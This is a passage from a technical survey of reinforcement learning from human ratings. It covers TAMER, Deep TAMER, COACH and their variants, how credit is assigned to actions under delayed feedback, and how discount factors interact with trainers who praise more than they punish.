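In the second task, Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two steep hills and has to go back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. The agent chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds. A person cannot see an action, judge it and press a key that quickly, so the agent has usually taken several more actions before the rating arrives.

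Knox and Stone handle this with a probability distribution f over the trainer's delay, which is the time between the action she is judging and her key press. They assume that each rating refers to one action. An action's credit is the probability that it was the one she meant. If the action started t_start seconds before the rating and ended t_end seconds before it, then

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t_end to x = t_start

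For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The density is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that range and zero outside it. Suppose that the trainer presses the key for +1 exactly as a step ends, that each recent step has a single feature of its own with a value of 1, that all weights are zero, and that the step size is 0.1.

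| When the step took place | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit | Weight after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s before the rating | 0 s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.30–0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.0375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 | 0.0375 |

To calculate the last column, the agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit and adds up the results to get one combined example for the whole window. The model predicts 0 for this example, so the error is 1. Each weight then moves by 0.1 × 1 × credit. The most recent step gets no credit because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet.

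The agent cannot tell from one rating which of the three credited steps the trainer liked. As training continues, the same action shares credit with different actions, which gives the agent a chance to separate their effects. Knox and Stone admit that a rating will sometimes refer to more than one action, but they expect this to do little harm because the credit is already spread over several recent actions.

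### Choosing the delay distribution

Knox and Stone based the lower limit of 0.2 seconds on a psychologist's measurements of how quickly people respond in visual search tasks. They had less evidence for the rest of the distribution. Besides the uniform range, they illustrated the method with a gamma distribution with shape 2.0, scale 0.28 and a mean of 0.56 seconds. It rises quickly to a peak and has a long, thin tail that allows for an occasional slow rating.

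Poole and Lee describe the choice of distribution as largely unexplored, and note that researchers often just use a uniform range based on typical reaction times. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used the gamma distribution for spoken feedback. However, its agent learned from recordings and did not choose its own actions, so a badly assigned rating could not affect what the agent did next or what the trainer then saw.

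A rough guess at the delay seems to be much better than none. *DQN-TAMER*, which combines ratings with environment reward, found that human feedback could make learning worse if the agent treated each rating as immediate. Its algorithm assumes a distribution of delays, and it still learned successfully when the actual delays followed a different one. The paper also points out that a person's delay varies with her concentration and with how complicated the situation is. TAMER uses one distribution for every rating in a session.

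### Teaching a robot by comparing similar situations

The weighted sum in Tetris relies on features that earlier researchers had found useful. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used a different kind of model for a wheeled robot called Nexi. The robot sensed the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move around the room, and chose to turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Nexi's only reward came from the trainer, who held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

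Nexi predicted the rating for turning left by averaging the ratings of earlier left turns it had made when the object was in a similar position. The number of turns it averaged was the square root of the number available, rounded down, so with 30 rated left turns it used the five most similar. As training goes on, the average includes more ratings, so a single mistaken rating has less influence.

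Early in training, though, one harsh rating could have made the robot avoid an action in every situation. The designers therefore shrank each old rating towards zero, and shrank it more the further the old situation was from the current one. With both features scaled to run from 0 to 1, a rating from a situation 0.4 units away counted for 80% of its value. They also made the robot repeat its previous action when several actions had the same predicted rating, whereas the Tetris agent would have picked one at random. The robot then changed actions less often, which made it easier for the trainer to see what she was rating.

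Knox taught Nexi five behaviours with this system, including going to the object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. From one behaviour to the next, he changed only the ratings and how he moved the object. This shows that the same model can represent several behaviours, but because Knox helped design the system, it doesn't show that an ordinary user could teach them.

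### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

Deep TAMER replaced the hand-chosen features with images of the game screen. In the bowling game, the model's input was the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 numbers. The agent could move its character up or down, bowl, or do nothing. While the ball was rolling, it could use up or down once to make the ball spin.

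A network with that many inputs has too many weights to learn from a few hundred key presses. *Deep TAMER* therefore trained most of the network before any person took part. It collected screens from an agent playing at random and used them to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original from the compressed version. Training minimised the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, so this stage needed no ratings. The encoder reduced the 51,200 numbers to 100, and its 76,035 parameters then stayed fixed.

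During live training, the agent had to learn only a small network that turns those 100 numbers into four predicted ratings, one for each action. The network had two hidden layers of 16 units and about 2,000 weights. Because it predicted the ratings from the current screens, the agent did not need to compute what the screen would look like after each action, unlike the Tetris agent, which computed the resulting boards.

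The encoder learns what varies on the screen, which may differ from what the trainer cares about. It could drop a small detail that hardly affects the reconstruction error, and ratings could not restore that detail because they never change the encoder. In bowling, the compressed screens evidently kept enough information for people to teach the game.

### Fitting one action or a whole window

Deep TAMER also changed how the model learns from a delayed rating. For each recent state and action, paired with a rating h, it minimises the loss

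w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight w is the same integral as TAMER's credit. It is large for actions the trainer probably meant to rate and zero for actions she could not have meant. For every action with a positive weight, the model's prediction moves towards the full rating, at a speed that depends on the weight.

TAMER's 2009 algorithm instead compares the rating with the credit-weighted sum of the predictions for the whole window. Its loss is

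½ × (h − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

where cᵢ is the credit of action i. Knox later developed another version, which he and his colleagues used on Nexi. It gives each action a label of its own by adding up the action's shares of all the ratings that could refer to it. Poole and Lee call the 2009 version "delay-weighted, individual reward" and the later one "delay-weighted, aggregate reward".

Suppose the three credited steps from the Mountain Car example repeat in the same order, and the trainer gives a single +1 each time. All three methods start with predictions of zero, but their predictions converge to different values.

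| Method | Stops changing when | Final predictions (credits 0.25, 0.375, 0.375) |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 | The weighted sum of the predictions equals the rating | 0.73, 1.09, 1.09 |
| TAMER, later version | Each prediction equals the action's total share of the ratings | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 |
| Deep TAMER | Each prediction equals the rating | 1, 1, 1 |

The difference can also determine whether a rating changes the model at all. Suppose two recent actions each have a credit of 0.5, the model predicts +2 for one and 0 for the other, and the trainer gives +1. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so the 2009 algorithm finds no error and changes nothing. Deep TAMER lowers the first prediction and raises the second, both towards +1.

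*Deep TAMER* argues that its loss better reflects the idea that a rating applies to an individual action, but the 2009 loss follows from the same idea. If the trainer means one action and the agent knows only the probability that each action was the one meant, it should expect the sum of the actions' individual ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Under Deep TAMER's loss, a useless action that often comes just before a good one gradually takes on some of the good action's praise, because it falls in the window for that praise. The 2009 loss can separate the two actions if they sometimes occur apart.

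In the bowling experiment, agents trained with Deep TAMER learned the game and agents trained with the original TAMER did not. The two systems differed in their networks and in how often they reused each rating, as well as in their loss, so the experiment does not show which loss is better. *Deep TAMER* attributes the original's failure mainly to its linear model, which could not extract useful information from the screen images.

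### Using each rating many times

The original TAMER learns from each rating once and then discards it. A bowling agent makes about 20 decisions a second and, on average, about 25 decisions for each rating it receives. Deep TAMER therefore stores every rating in a replay buffer, together with all the states and actions that have a positive weight for it.

The agent learns from each new rating immediately, so that the trainer can see an effect. It also stores every rating in a buffer, which came to hold roughly 1,000 ratings in a 15-minute session. Every 10 time steps, it learns from a random batch of these stored ratings. In 100 steps it makes about four updates from new ratings and 10 from stored ones.

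Replay buffers are common in deep reinforcement learning, mainly to keep training stable. Deep TAMER uses one because ratings are scarce, and replay lets the agent learn from each rating more than once. Replaying the ratings adds no new information, and it also repeats any mistakes in them. If the trainer presses the wrong key in the first minute, the agent may learn from that mistake again at any point in the session.

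### Waiting for the pins to fall

The delay distribution can matter a lot, as it did in Bowling. Deep TAMER's trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell before rating a throw, so their ratings came between two and four seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result.

*Deep TAMER* compared two distributions of credit. Nine people trained agents with a uniform window of up to 4 seconds, and eight used Gamma(2.0, 0.28). The agents trained with the uniform window did better. The gamma distribution puts only about 1% of the credit on the period from two to four seconds before the rating, while the uniform window puts a little over half of it there. With the gamma distribution, nearly all the credit for a strike went to whatever the agent was doing while the pins were falling.

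The paper gives the lower end of the uniform window as 0.2 seconds where it explains the method and as 0.28 seconds where it reports the comparison. This makes almost no difference to the result, because the period from two to four seconds gets 53% of the credit with the first value and 54% with the second.

The wide window also gives credit to irrelevant actions. At 20 decisions a second, a window from 0.2 to 4 seconds covers about 76 actions and gives each just over 1% of the credit, though most have no effect on how many pins fall. This may be tolerable in bowling, where only a few decisions affect each throw. In a driving game, where the right action can change several times in four seconds, the same window would mix praise for one turn with praise for the next. *Deep TAMER* tested only these two distributions, and only on bowling.

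### What happens when the trainer is distracted or slow

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent often has to work out which of a thousand earlier moves led to a reward at the end of a game. TAMER avoids this problem by depending on an attentive trainer. Knox and Stone assume that she has already worked out which moves help, and that she rates a move soon after seeing it.

If the trainer stops paying attention and stops pressing keys, the damage is limited because the agent keeps its current model. If she is distracted but keeps rating, her late ratings are assigned to the wrong actions, and the agent cannot recognise them as late. Designers can try to hold her attention with informative displays, as Li, Hung and colleagues did in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*.

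Another response is to ask for ratings. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares good/bad ratings that people give a robot whenever they choose with ratings that the system requests at a preset rate. A good/bad rating takes little effort but contains little information, so the robot needs many, and regular requests are one way to get enough. Requests would also change the first step of TAMER's loop. An unanswered request is clearer evidence than ordinary silence that the person is not responding, and a request about a particular movement leaves less doubt about what the answer refers to. However, the person can no longer decide when to work, so the study measures human effort as well as how well the robot learns.

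Even a fully attentive trainer can be unable to judge quickly, as with the bowling pins. A longer window helps when the result comes a few seconds later. If the result takes an hour, or if the trainer cannot see part of the behaviour, no reaction-time distribution will connect her rating to the right action. Knox and Stone left such tasks for future work.

Trainers can also rate the wrong action because they and the agent perceive different things. Nexi took a moment to accelerate, so the trainer still saw the old movement for a short time after each change of action. Knox and colleagues solved this by making each action last longer, 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for anything else.

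A worse problem came from the cameras that tracked the object. When the object moved out of their range, Nexi kept using its last known position. The trainer rated the robot's movement relative to the object's real position, but the robot attached the rating to the old one, so the model would learn something false even if the trainer's judgement and timing were perfect. This was the most common cause of failed training sessions, and the fix was an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

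### What happens when the trainer's standards change

Ĥ(s, a) predicts one rating for each action in each state, so no fixed version of it can fit a trainer whose standards drift. From the start, Knox and Stone called the trainer's ratings a moving target and recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent ratings.

TAMER's fixed step size automatically gives older ratings less influence. If each new rating moves a prediction a tenth of the way to the new value, then after 22 more ratings of the same action, everything before them has less than a tenth of the influence on the prediction. The agent can therefore adapt to a trainer who changes her mind partway through about what she wants.

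Deep TAMER's replay buffer can keep the agent learning from outdated ratings. It samples ratings from the whole session with equal probability, so if ratings arrive at a steady rate, about a third of the samples at the end of a 15-minute session come from the first five minutes. If the trainer at first praised any throw that hit a pin and later praised only strikes, the agent keeps relearning the old standard alongside the new one. The buffer makes better use of ratings when the trainer's standards are stable, but discarding old ratings is safer when standards change. *Deep TAMER* did not test buffers that favour recent ratings.

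Newer work changes what the model predicts. Pref-GUIDE, for example, learns from comparisons between ratings given within the same five seconds. Performance dropped noticeably when Ji and Chen compared ratings from the whole session instead. Removing the rule that treats nearly equal ratings as a tie also hurt performance, because the model then learned from differences too small to mean anything. They used the same window and margin for all 50 people, and suggest that a short warm-up session could set both for each person.

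*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also trains its model on the ranking of ratings, but people rate recorded stretches of behaviour. They can watch a whole recording before rating it, and each rating belongs to a known recording, so the model needs no delay distribution. Real users gave quite different ratings to stretches that had earned similar environment reward, and some used certain rating levels only once. Agents trained on their ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. However, the trainer cannot watch the agent respond and correct it immediately, as in live teaching.

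Both newer models still assume that a rating describes the behaviour itself. If trainers rate an action relative to the agent's recent behaviour, as COACH assumes, they will give similar states different ratings. According to Poole and Lee, this kind of variation is why TAMER tends to forget what it has learned.

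## Changing the policy directly with each rating

An agent can learn from ratings without predicting them. It stores a policy that gives each action a probability in each state, and every rating changes those probabilities directly. A positive rating makes the rated action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The agent can then discard the rating.

### Ratings as ordinary reward

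The plainest version uses an actor-critic algorithm, a standard kind of reinforcement learning with two learned parts. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the value of each state. After each action, which leads from state s to state s′ and earns reward r, the algorithm computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The actor makes an action more likely if δ is positive, meaning the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if δ is negative. A designer can replace r with a human rating without changing anything else.

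Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a controller for an artificial arm. Such arms turn electrical signals from the wearer's muscles into movement, and specialists usually have to calibrate the controllers. The researchers recorded muscle signals from the arm of one able-bodied person, who reached, relaxed or retracted the arm on a cue every ten seconds. They fed the recordings to a simulated arm, and the agent controlled the speeds of its elbow and wrist. A user watched the simulated arm on a screen, with the target position drawn over it, and could press keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Without a key press, the reward was zero.

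After less than ten minutes of interaction with a user, whose ratings were its only reward, the simulated arm followed its targets for most of a test on signals recorded on a different day. A second controller, trained with a programmed reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of their targets and −0.5 otherwise, also followed the targets most of the time, but it had two and a half times as many learning steps. Pilarski and colleagues plotted the joint angles but gave no error figures, so it is hard to say which controller was better. The human-trained arm sometimes settled slightly off target, which they attributed mostly to what the user had accepted as good enough.

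Treating ratings as ordinary reward can discourage good actions when the trainer stops responding. Suppose that, after steady praise, the critic values both the current state and the next at 10, with γ = 0.99. If the trainer says nothing, δ = 0 + 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and the actor makes a good action slightly less likely. Pilarski and colleagues warned of a similar problem. Their controller tries a wider range of movements when rewards differ from its predictions, so a long period of inconsistent ratings can make a good policy worse.

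### The advantage of an action

MacGlashan and colleagues got rid of the critic by assuming that the trainer already does its job. On this view a rating estimates the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Both values assume the agent's current policy, so V(s) equals the average of the Q values weighted by the probability of each action.

Suppose a state offers three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, and the agent behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay fixed. The advantages still change as the agent changes how often it picks each action in this state.

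| Probabilities of the worst, middle and best action | V(s) | Advantage of the worst | Advantage of the middle | Advantage of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.03 | −0.03 | +0.97 | +1.97 |
| one third each | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 1.97 | −1.97 | −0.97 | +0.03 |

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to praise a mediocre action at first but punish it later, to give more praise for bigger improvements, and to give less as good behaviour becomes routine. Ratings that matched the advantage would follow all three patterns. The group's virtual-dog experiment supports the idea that ratings depend on past behaviour, but its results only partly fit the advantage.

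In every row of the table, the best action has the highest advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that TAMER should therefore also work with advantage ratings, provided its model updates quickly enough as they change. But the model learns from ratings given at different times. If the trainer gave the middle action +0.97 early on and now gives the best action +0.03, a model that retains both ratings will rank the middle action first until the agent tries it again and the trainer rates it negatively.

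### Deriving the update

COACH's update comes from a general result about policies. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, and ρ for the expected return from the start. The direction in which to change θ to raise ρ fastest is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that raises the probability of action a fastest.

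The agent can't add this up over every state and action, but it can estimate the sum from the steps it takes. It takes common actions more often than rare ones, so it divides each step's contribution by the action's probability to compensate. The estimate is then the average, over the steps taken, of

[∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)] × Q(s, a)

Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) does not change this average. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and any amount common to all the actions cancels out. That turns Q into the advantage, and COACH puts the trainer's rating f in its place:

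change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α is the step size.

Suppose an agent has three actions with equal preference scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities of one third each. The agent takes the second action, the trainer gives +1, and α is 0.3. The second action's score rises by 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2, and the other two fall by 0.1 each. The probabilities become 30%, 40% and 30%. A rating of −1 would have cut the second action's probability to 27%. With no rating, f is zero and nothing changes.

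### Delays, traces and repeated presses

A robot that acts 30 times a second gets its ratings late, and for most actions it gets none. The real-time version of COACH assumes a fixed delay of d steps. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, which it updates at every step:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. If the trainer presses several times in quick succession, f is the sum of the presses.

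The trainer can choose how far back a rating applies, because the algorithm keeps several traces that fade at different speeds. On MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, the delay d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Ratings of +1 and −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, so an action from a second earlier counted for about a fifth as much as the latest one. A separate button gave +4 with λ = 0.9999. An action from two minutes earlier then still counted for about 70% as much as the latest one, so pressing the button approved almost everything the robot had done so far.

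### What the convergence result assumes

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average rating for each action equals Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in the state. A trainer can therefore be too generous in a state, as long as she overrates every action there by the same amount. Ho and colleagues' trainers were still praising their dog's correct steps after a perfect week, when the true advantage was about zero, but that alone would not prevent COACH from reaching a local optimum.

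The rest of the assumption is more demanding, because the trainer would have to know the agent's current policy to rate correctly. Q(s, a) is the return the agent would get by taking action a in state s and then following that policy, so a step towards the door is worth little if the agent always turns back at the next tile. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that the trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner, and that in practice she estimates its policy by watching it.

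Shah and colleagues found that COACH leaves out a discount in the formula for ∇ρ. The formula reduces the weight of later states by a factor of γ for each step, but COACH gives an update at step 10 the same weight as one at step 0. Their corrected version, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and uses a trace that does not fade. They proved that it converges for three kinds of rating.

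- **Reward.** The trainer rates only the immediate result of an action. On average, E-COACH then makes the same updates as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that waits for the end of an episode and reinforces each action by the return that followed it.
- **Policy.** The trainer gives 1 if the action matches the behaviour she wants and 0 if it does not. Matching her every time earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any mismatch removes a term, so the policy with the highest return is the one she wants.
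- **Advantage.** Under any policy the advantages of later actions average zero, so the trace adds no bias and only the action's own advantage remains.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the gap with a row of five states. From the middle one, the agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. They say COACH ignores γ and always goes left, which is true if the trace does not fade. With λ = 0.5, COACH would credit the first step left with 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and go right. The other half of the objection still holds, because a fading trace doesn't give later states less weight.

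Shah and colleagues write in their summary that the original COACH can go wrong under all three kinds of rating, but in their detailed analysis they accept that it should converge with advantage ratings, the kind it was designed for. Their proof for policy ratings also assumes that the 1s continue forever. If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, the 1s stop too, and an agent can get a higher total by delaying reaching the goal.

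The correction also creates a practical problem, because later ratings have less effect. With γ = 0.99 and 30 decisions a second, a rating given ten seconds into an episode would have about 5% of the effect of one given at the start. That may suit short episodes in a simulated grid, where Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, but if a trainer worked continuously with a robot, her ratings would soon have almost no effect.

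### Three kinds of simulated trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues tested how well an algorithm learns from a kind of rating it was not designed for. Their agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid while avoiding a row of forbidden cells, and a program supplied the ratings. They compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises return, and ran each combination of algorithm and rating type 99 times.

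| Simulated ratings | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden cells | Learned the task | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| The same, plus +1 for every correct step | Failed | Good, slightly ahead of COACH | Good |
| The advantage under the current policy | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

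Only COACH could handle all three, though it needed the right trace for the first. However, the program calculated the advantages exactly, which no human trainer can do. The test also used a version of TAMER that added each rating to its estimate for an action, whereas TAMER normally moves its estimate towards the rating. The 29% failure rate is therefore weak evidence about TAMER as Knox and Stone designed it.

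### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used the real-time version on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. At each step the robot could move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. Its input was a set of hand-designed image features that picked out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, gave ratings with a Nintendo Wii controller, and these ratings were the robot's only reward.

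The trainer taught the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including checking that it worked. Three were simple: follow the ball; approach the ball when it was far and back away when it was near; and turn away from the ball when it was far and back away when it was near.

The trainer taught the other two behaviours in parts. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught the same for the cylinder alone, and finally put both in the room. To make it go to the cylinder, the trainer used lure training, a technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed the +4 button once, which reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball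 to lead it.

TAMER, using the same image features, learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two taught in parts. In the back-and-forth task, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course. It failed at lure training because it spreads each rating over actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so the trainer had no button for approving the whole approach. This second failure was predictable from the design. It shows that a long trace is useful for lure training, but a trainer could have tried to teach TAMER the same behaviour by rating each movement towards the cylinder.

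### How praise can make an agent unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues also built a case in which praise reliably makes TAMER worse. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and go forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and rewarded staying still with many rapid presses, which added up to a large rating. The trainer then showed it the cylinder alone and taught it to go forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot moved forward.

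For example, suppose that with both objects in view, the model predicts a rating of 4 for staying and 3.8 for going forward. The trainer gives +1 for staying. The error is 1 − 4 = −3, so with a step size of 0.1 the prediction for staying drops to 3.7. Going forward now has the higher prediction, so the robot goes forward. COACH doesn't compare the rating with a prediction, so any positive rating for staying makes staying more likely.

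A trainer who always gave the same large rating for staying would never cause this unlearning, and TAMER assumes that kind of consistency. But people give weaker praise as an agent improves, so the conditions for unlearning can arise in ordinary training. We don't know how often they do, because MacGlashan and colleagues chose the sequence of ratings to produce the effect.

COACH has the opposite weakness. Every positive rating raises an action's score, so steady praise for a mediocre action can make it so likely that the agent stops trying others. With the softmax policy from the earlier example, a rating's effect is proportional to 1 minus the action's probability, so a punishment changes the score of an action with a probability of 99.9% less than a six-hundredth as much as it would at one third.

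### What one expert trainer cannot show

The TurtleBot study shows that someone can quickly train a robot this way, but not how many people could. The only trainer was a co-author, who knew that COACH treats silence as neutral and that the +4 button credits actions far back in time, and who used the tapering praise the algorithm was designed for. With one trainer, we can't separate the algorithm's contribution from the trainer's skill or tell how much results would vary. MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative and give no success rates or repeated trials.

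This weakens the comparison with TAMER most, because a trainer who gradually gives less praise is using a style that suits COACH and can make TAMER unlearn. The test would be fairer if the trainers didn't know which algorithm they were training. *Deep TAMER* at least used nine trainers, who each practised for ten minutes before the recorded session, but it did not test COACH.

### Deep COACH and the problem of old ratings

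*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to learn from images in Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, the resulting Deep COACH uses a fixed, pre-trained encoder. Two of the authors taught the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 ratings, with no environment reward.

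Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but needed many more ratings before its behaviour began to change, and it stopped often while patrolling. The original COACH, with a linear policy on the same encoded images, did badly at both tasks. It sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and feedback could not change this. Deep COACH avoids this problem by adding a term to its update that keeps the actions' probabilities close together, so a few ratings can change which action is most likely.

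Deep COACH always takes the most likely action, because a trainer finds random behaviour hard to rate. However, this hides how likely the action was, so one with a probability of 40% can look exactly like one with 99%, although the advantages in the two cases may be very different.

To get more out of each rating, Deep COACH stores it with up to ten of the steps that led to it and replays these windows later. By then the policy has changed, so the algorithm weights each stored action by its present probability divided by its probability at the time. If an action's probability has risen from 20% to 60%, the action counts three times as much. This corrects for how often the agent would now take the action, but it doesn't update the rating. In the three-action example, an early +1 for the middle action stays in the buffer long after the trainer would have changed it to −1. Arumugam and colleagues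 saw the agent lapse occasionally after replaying old experience, but it nearly always recovered within a few updates, whereas some of the Deep TAMER agents never recovered from their lapses.

D-COACH, a related method, has the same difficulty. Despite its name, it learns from corrections such as "further left" instead of ratings. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that replaying old corrections can push D-COACH's policy in the wrong direction, so the method keeps only a small buffer of recent ones.

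### Choosing between a model and direct updates

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) traces the difference between TAMER and COACH to whether they assume a rating depends on the agent's current policy. If trainers judged actions by a fixed standard, learning a model of the ratings would be the better choice, because it makes fuller use of each one. A designer can also reuse the same ratings to train a different policy or a larger network.

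The model matters most after the trainer leaves. A COACH agent keeps acting on its last policy but stops improving, because nothing is left to rate its actions. Ji and Chen argue that constant supervision is too expensive to sustain, so Pref-GUIDE relies on a model once the person has gone. The drawback is that the model has to be fitted to ratings given under different standards.

Direct updates suit a trainer who stays with the agent and changes her standards as it improves. She can correct a mistake as soon as she sees it, and her old ratings cannot contradict her new ones. But she has to be there for everything the agent learns, and she has to reteach anything it forgets.

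Some designs combine the two. A later version of D-COACH keeps its policy and adds a model that predicts the correction a person would give to a given action in a given state. Because the model takes the action as an input, an old correction still applies to the action that prompted it, and the agent can replay that correction more safely. A similar model for ratings would also need the agent's policy as an input, since a person can rate the same action +1 under one policy and −1 under another.

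## How far ahead the agent should count ratings

An agent with a model of its trainer's ratings can use it to plan ahead, not just to pick the next action, by treating the predicted ratings as the reward in an ordinary Markov decision process and maximising the total it expects to receive. The designer then has to choose the discount factor γ. Because people give more praise than punishment, an agent trained with a value that suits a programmed reward can learn to avoid its goal.

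### The discount factors of earlier systems

Designers who use a programmed reward rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), noticed that everyone who had trained agents on human ratings had discounted the future more heavily than usual. Some of the values were unpublished, so Knox and Stone emailed the researchers to ask for them. The work they surveyed included systems already described and three robot-teaching projects, by Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), Suay and Chernova (2011) and León and colleagues (2011).

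An episodic task ends at a goal or a failure, and no later reward counts towards it. A continuing task goes on without end.

| System | Type of task | γ | Weight of a rating ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Either | 0 | 0 |
| Cobot | Continuing | 0.7 | 3% |
| Sophie's Kitchen | Episodic | 0.75 | 6% |
| Suay and Chernova | Continuing | 0.75 | 6% |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues | Episodic | 0.9 | 35% |
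| León and colleagues | Continuing | 0.9 | 35% |
| Pilarski and colleagues | Continuing | 0.99 | 90% |

Pilarski and colleagues' artificial arm is only an apparent exception. Its controller took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead was 200 steps away and counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one. Tenorio-Gonzalez's system, like Sophie's Kitchen, mixed human ratings with a programmed reward.

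### People praise more than they punish

In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of all ratings were positive. Even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 players gave more positive ratings than negative ones. Knox and Stone also checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines in a game, and they also gave more positive reward than negative.

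Generous ratings don't harm a myopic agent. If the trainer gives +2 for a good action and +1 for a poor one, the agent picks the good one, just as it would with 0 and −1. Generosity matters only when the agent adds ratings up and can influence how long it keeps receiving them.

### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in ten steps. The trainer gives +1 for each of them, and then the episode ends. The robot can also drive round in a loop, for which she gives 0.5 per step, perhaps because half of the loop heads in the right direction. The loop is a positive circuit, like the one that kept the virtual dog from its house. The two returns are

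loop = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

path = 1 + γ + … + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

| γ | Loop for ever | Path, then the episode ends | Path for ever, if the goal leads back to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 1 | Infinite | 10 | Infinite |

At γ = 0.9 the robot goes to the goal, and at γ = 0.99 it circles. Its behaviour switches at a γ of about 0.93, where γ¹⁰ = 0.5. The trainer has rated every step on the path to the goal twice as highly as every step of the loop, so her ratings correctly favour the path. At γ = 0.99 the robot still avoids the goal because it would receive no more reward after arriving.

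The trainer could try to compensate with a large reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, the last step would have to earn about 45 instead of 1, which would take many key presses. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough. Her alternative would be to ensure that no loop in the task earned a positive total, which Knox and Stone thought might be "severely unnatural" for a trainer. In 2012 they predicted that fully myopic agents would generally do best in episodic tasks with a goal.

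### Nineteen trainers' ratings at fifteen discount factors

They first tested this prediction on ratings that 19 people had already given to TAMER agents in Mountain Car. They fitted a reward model to each person's ratings and then held the models fixed. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned from each model at 15 values of γ. It had 4,000 attempts to get the car up the hill, and the researchers stopped any attempt that reached 400 steps.

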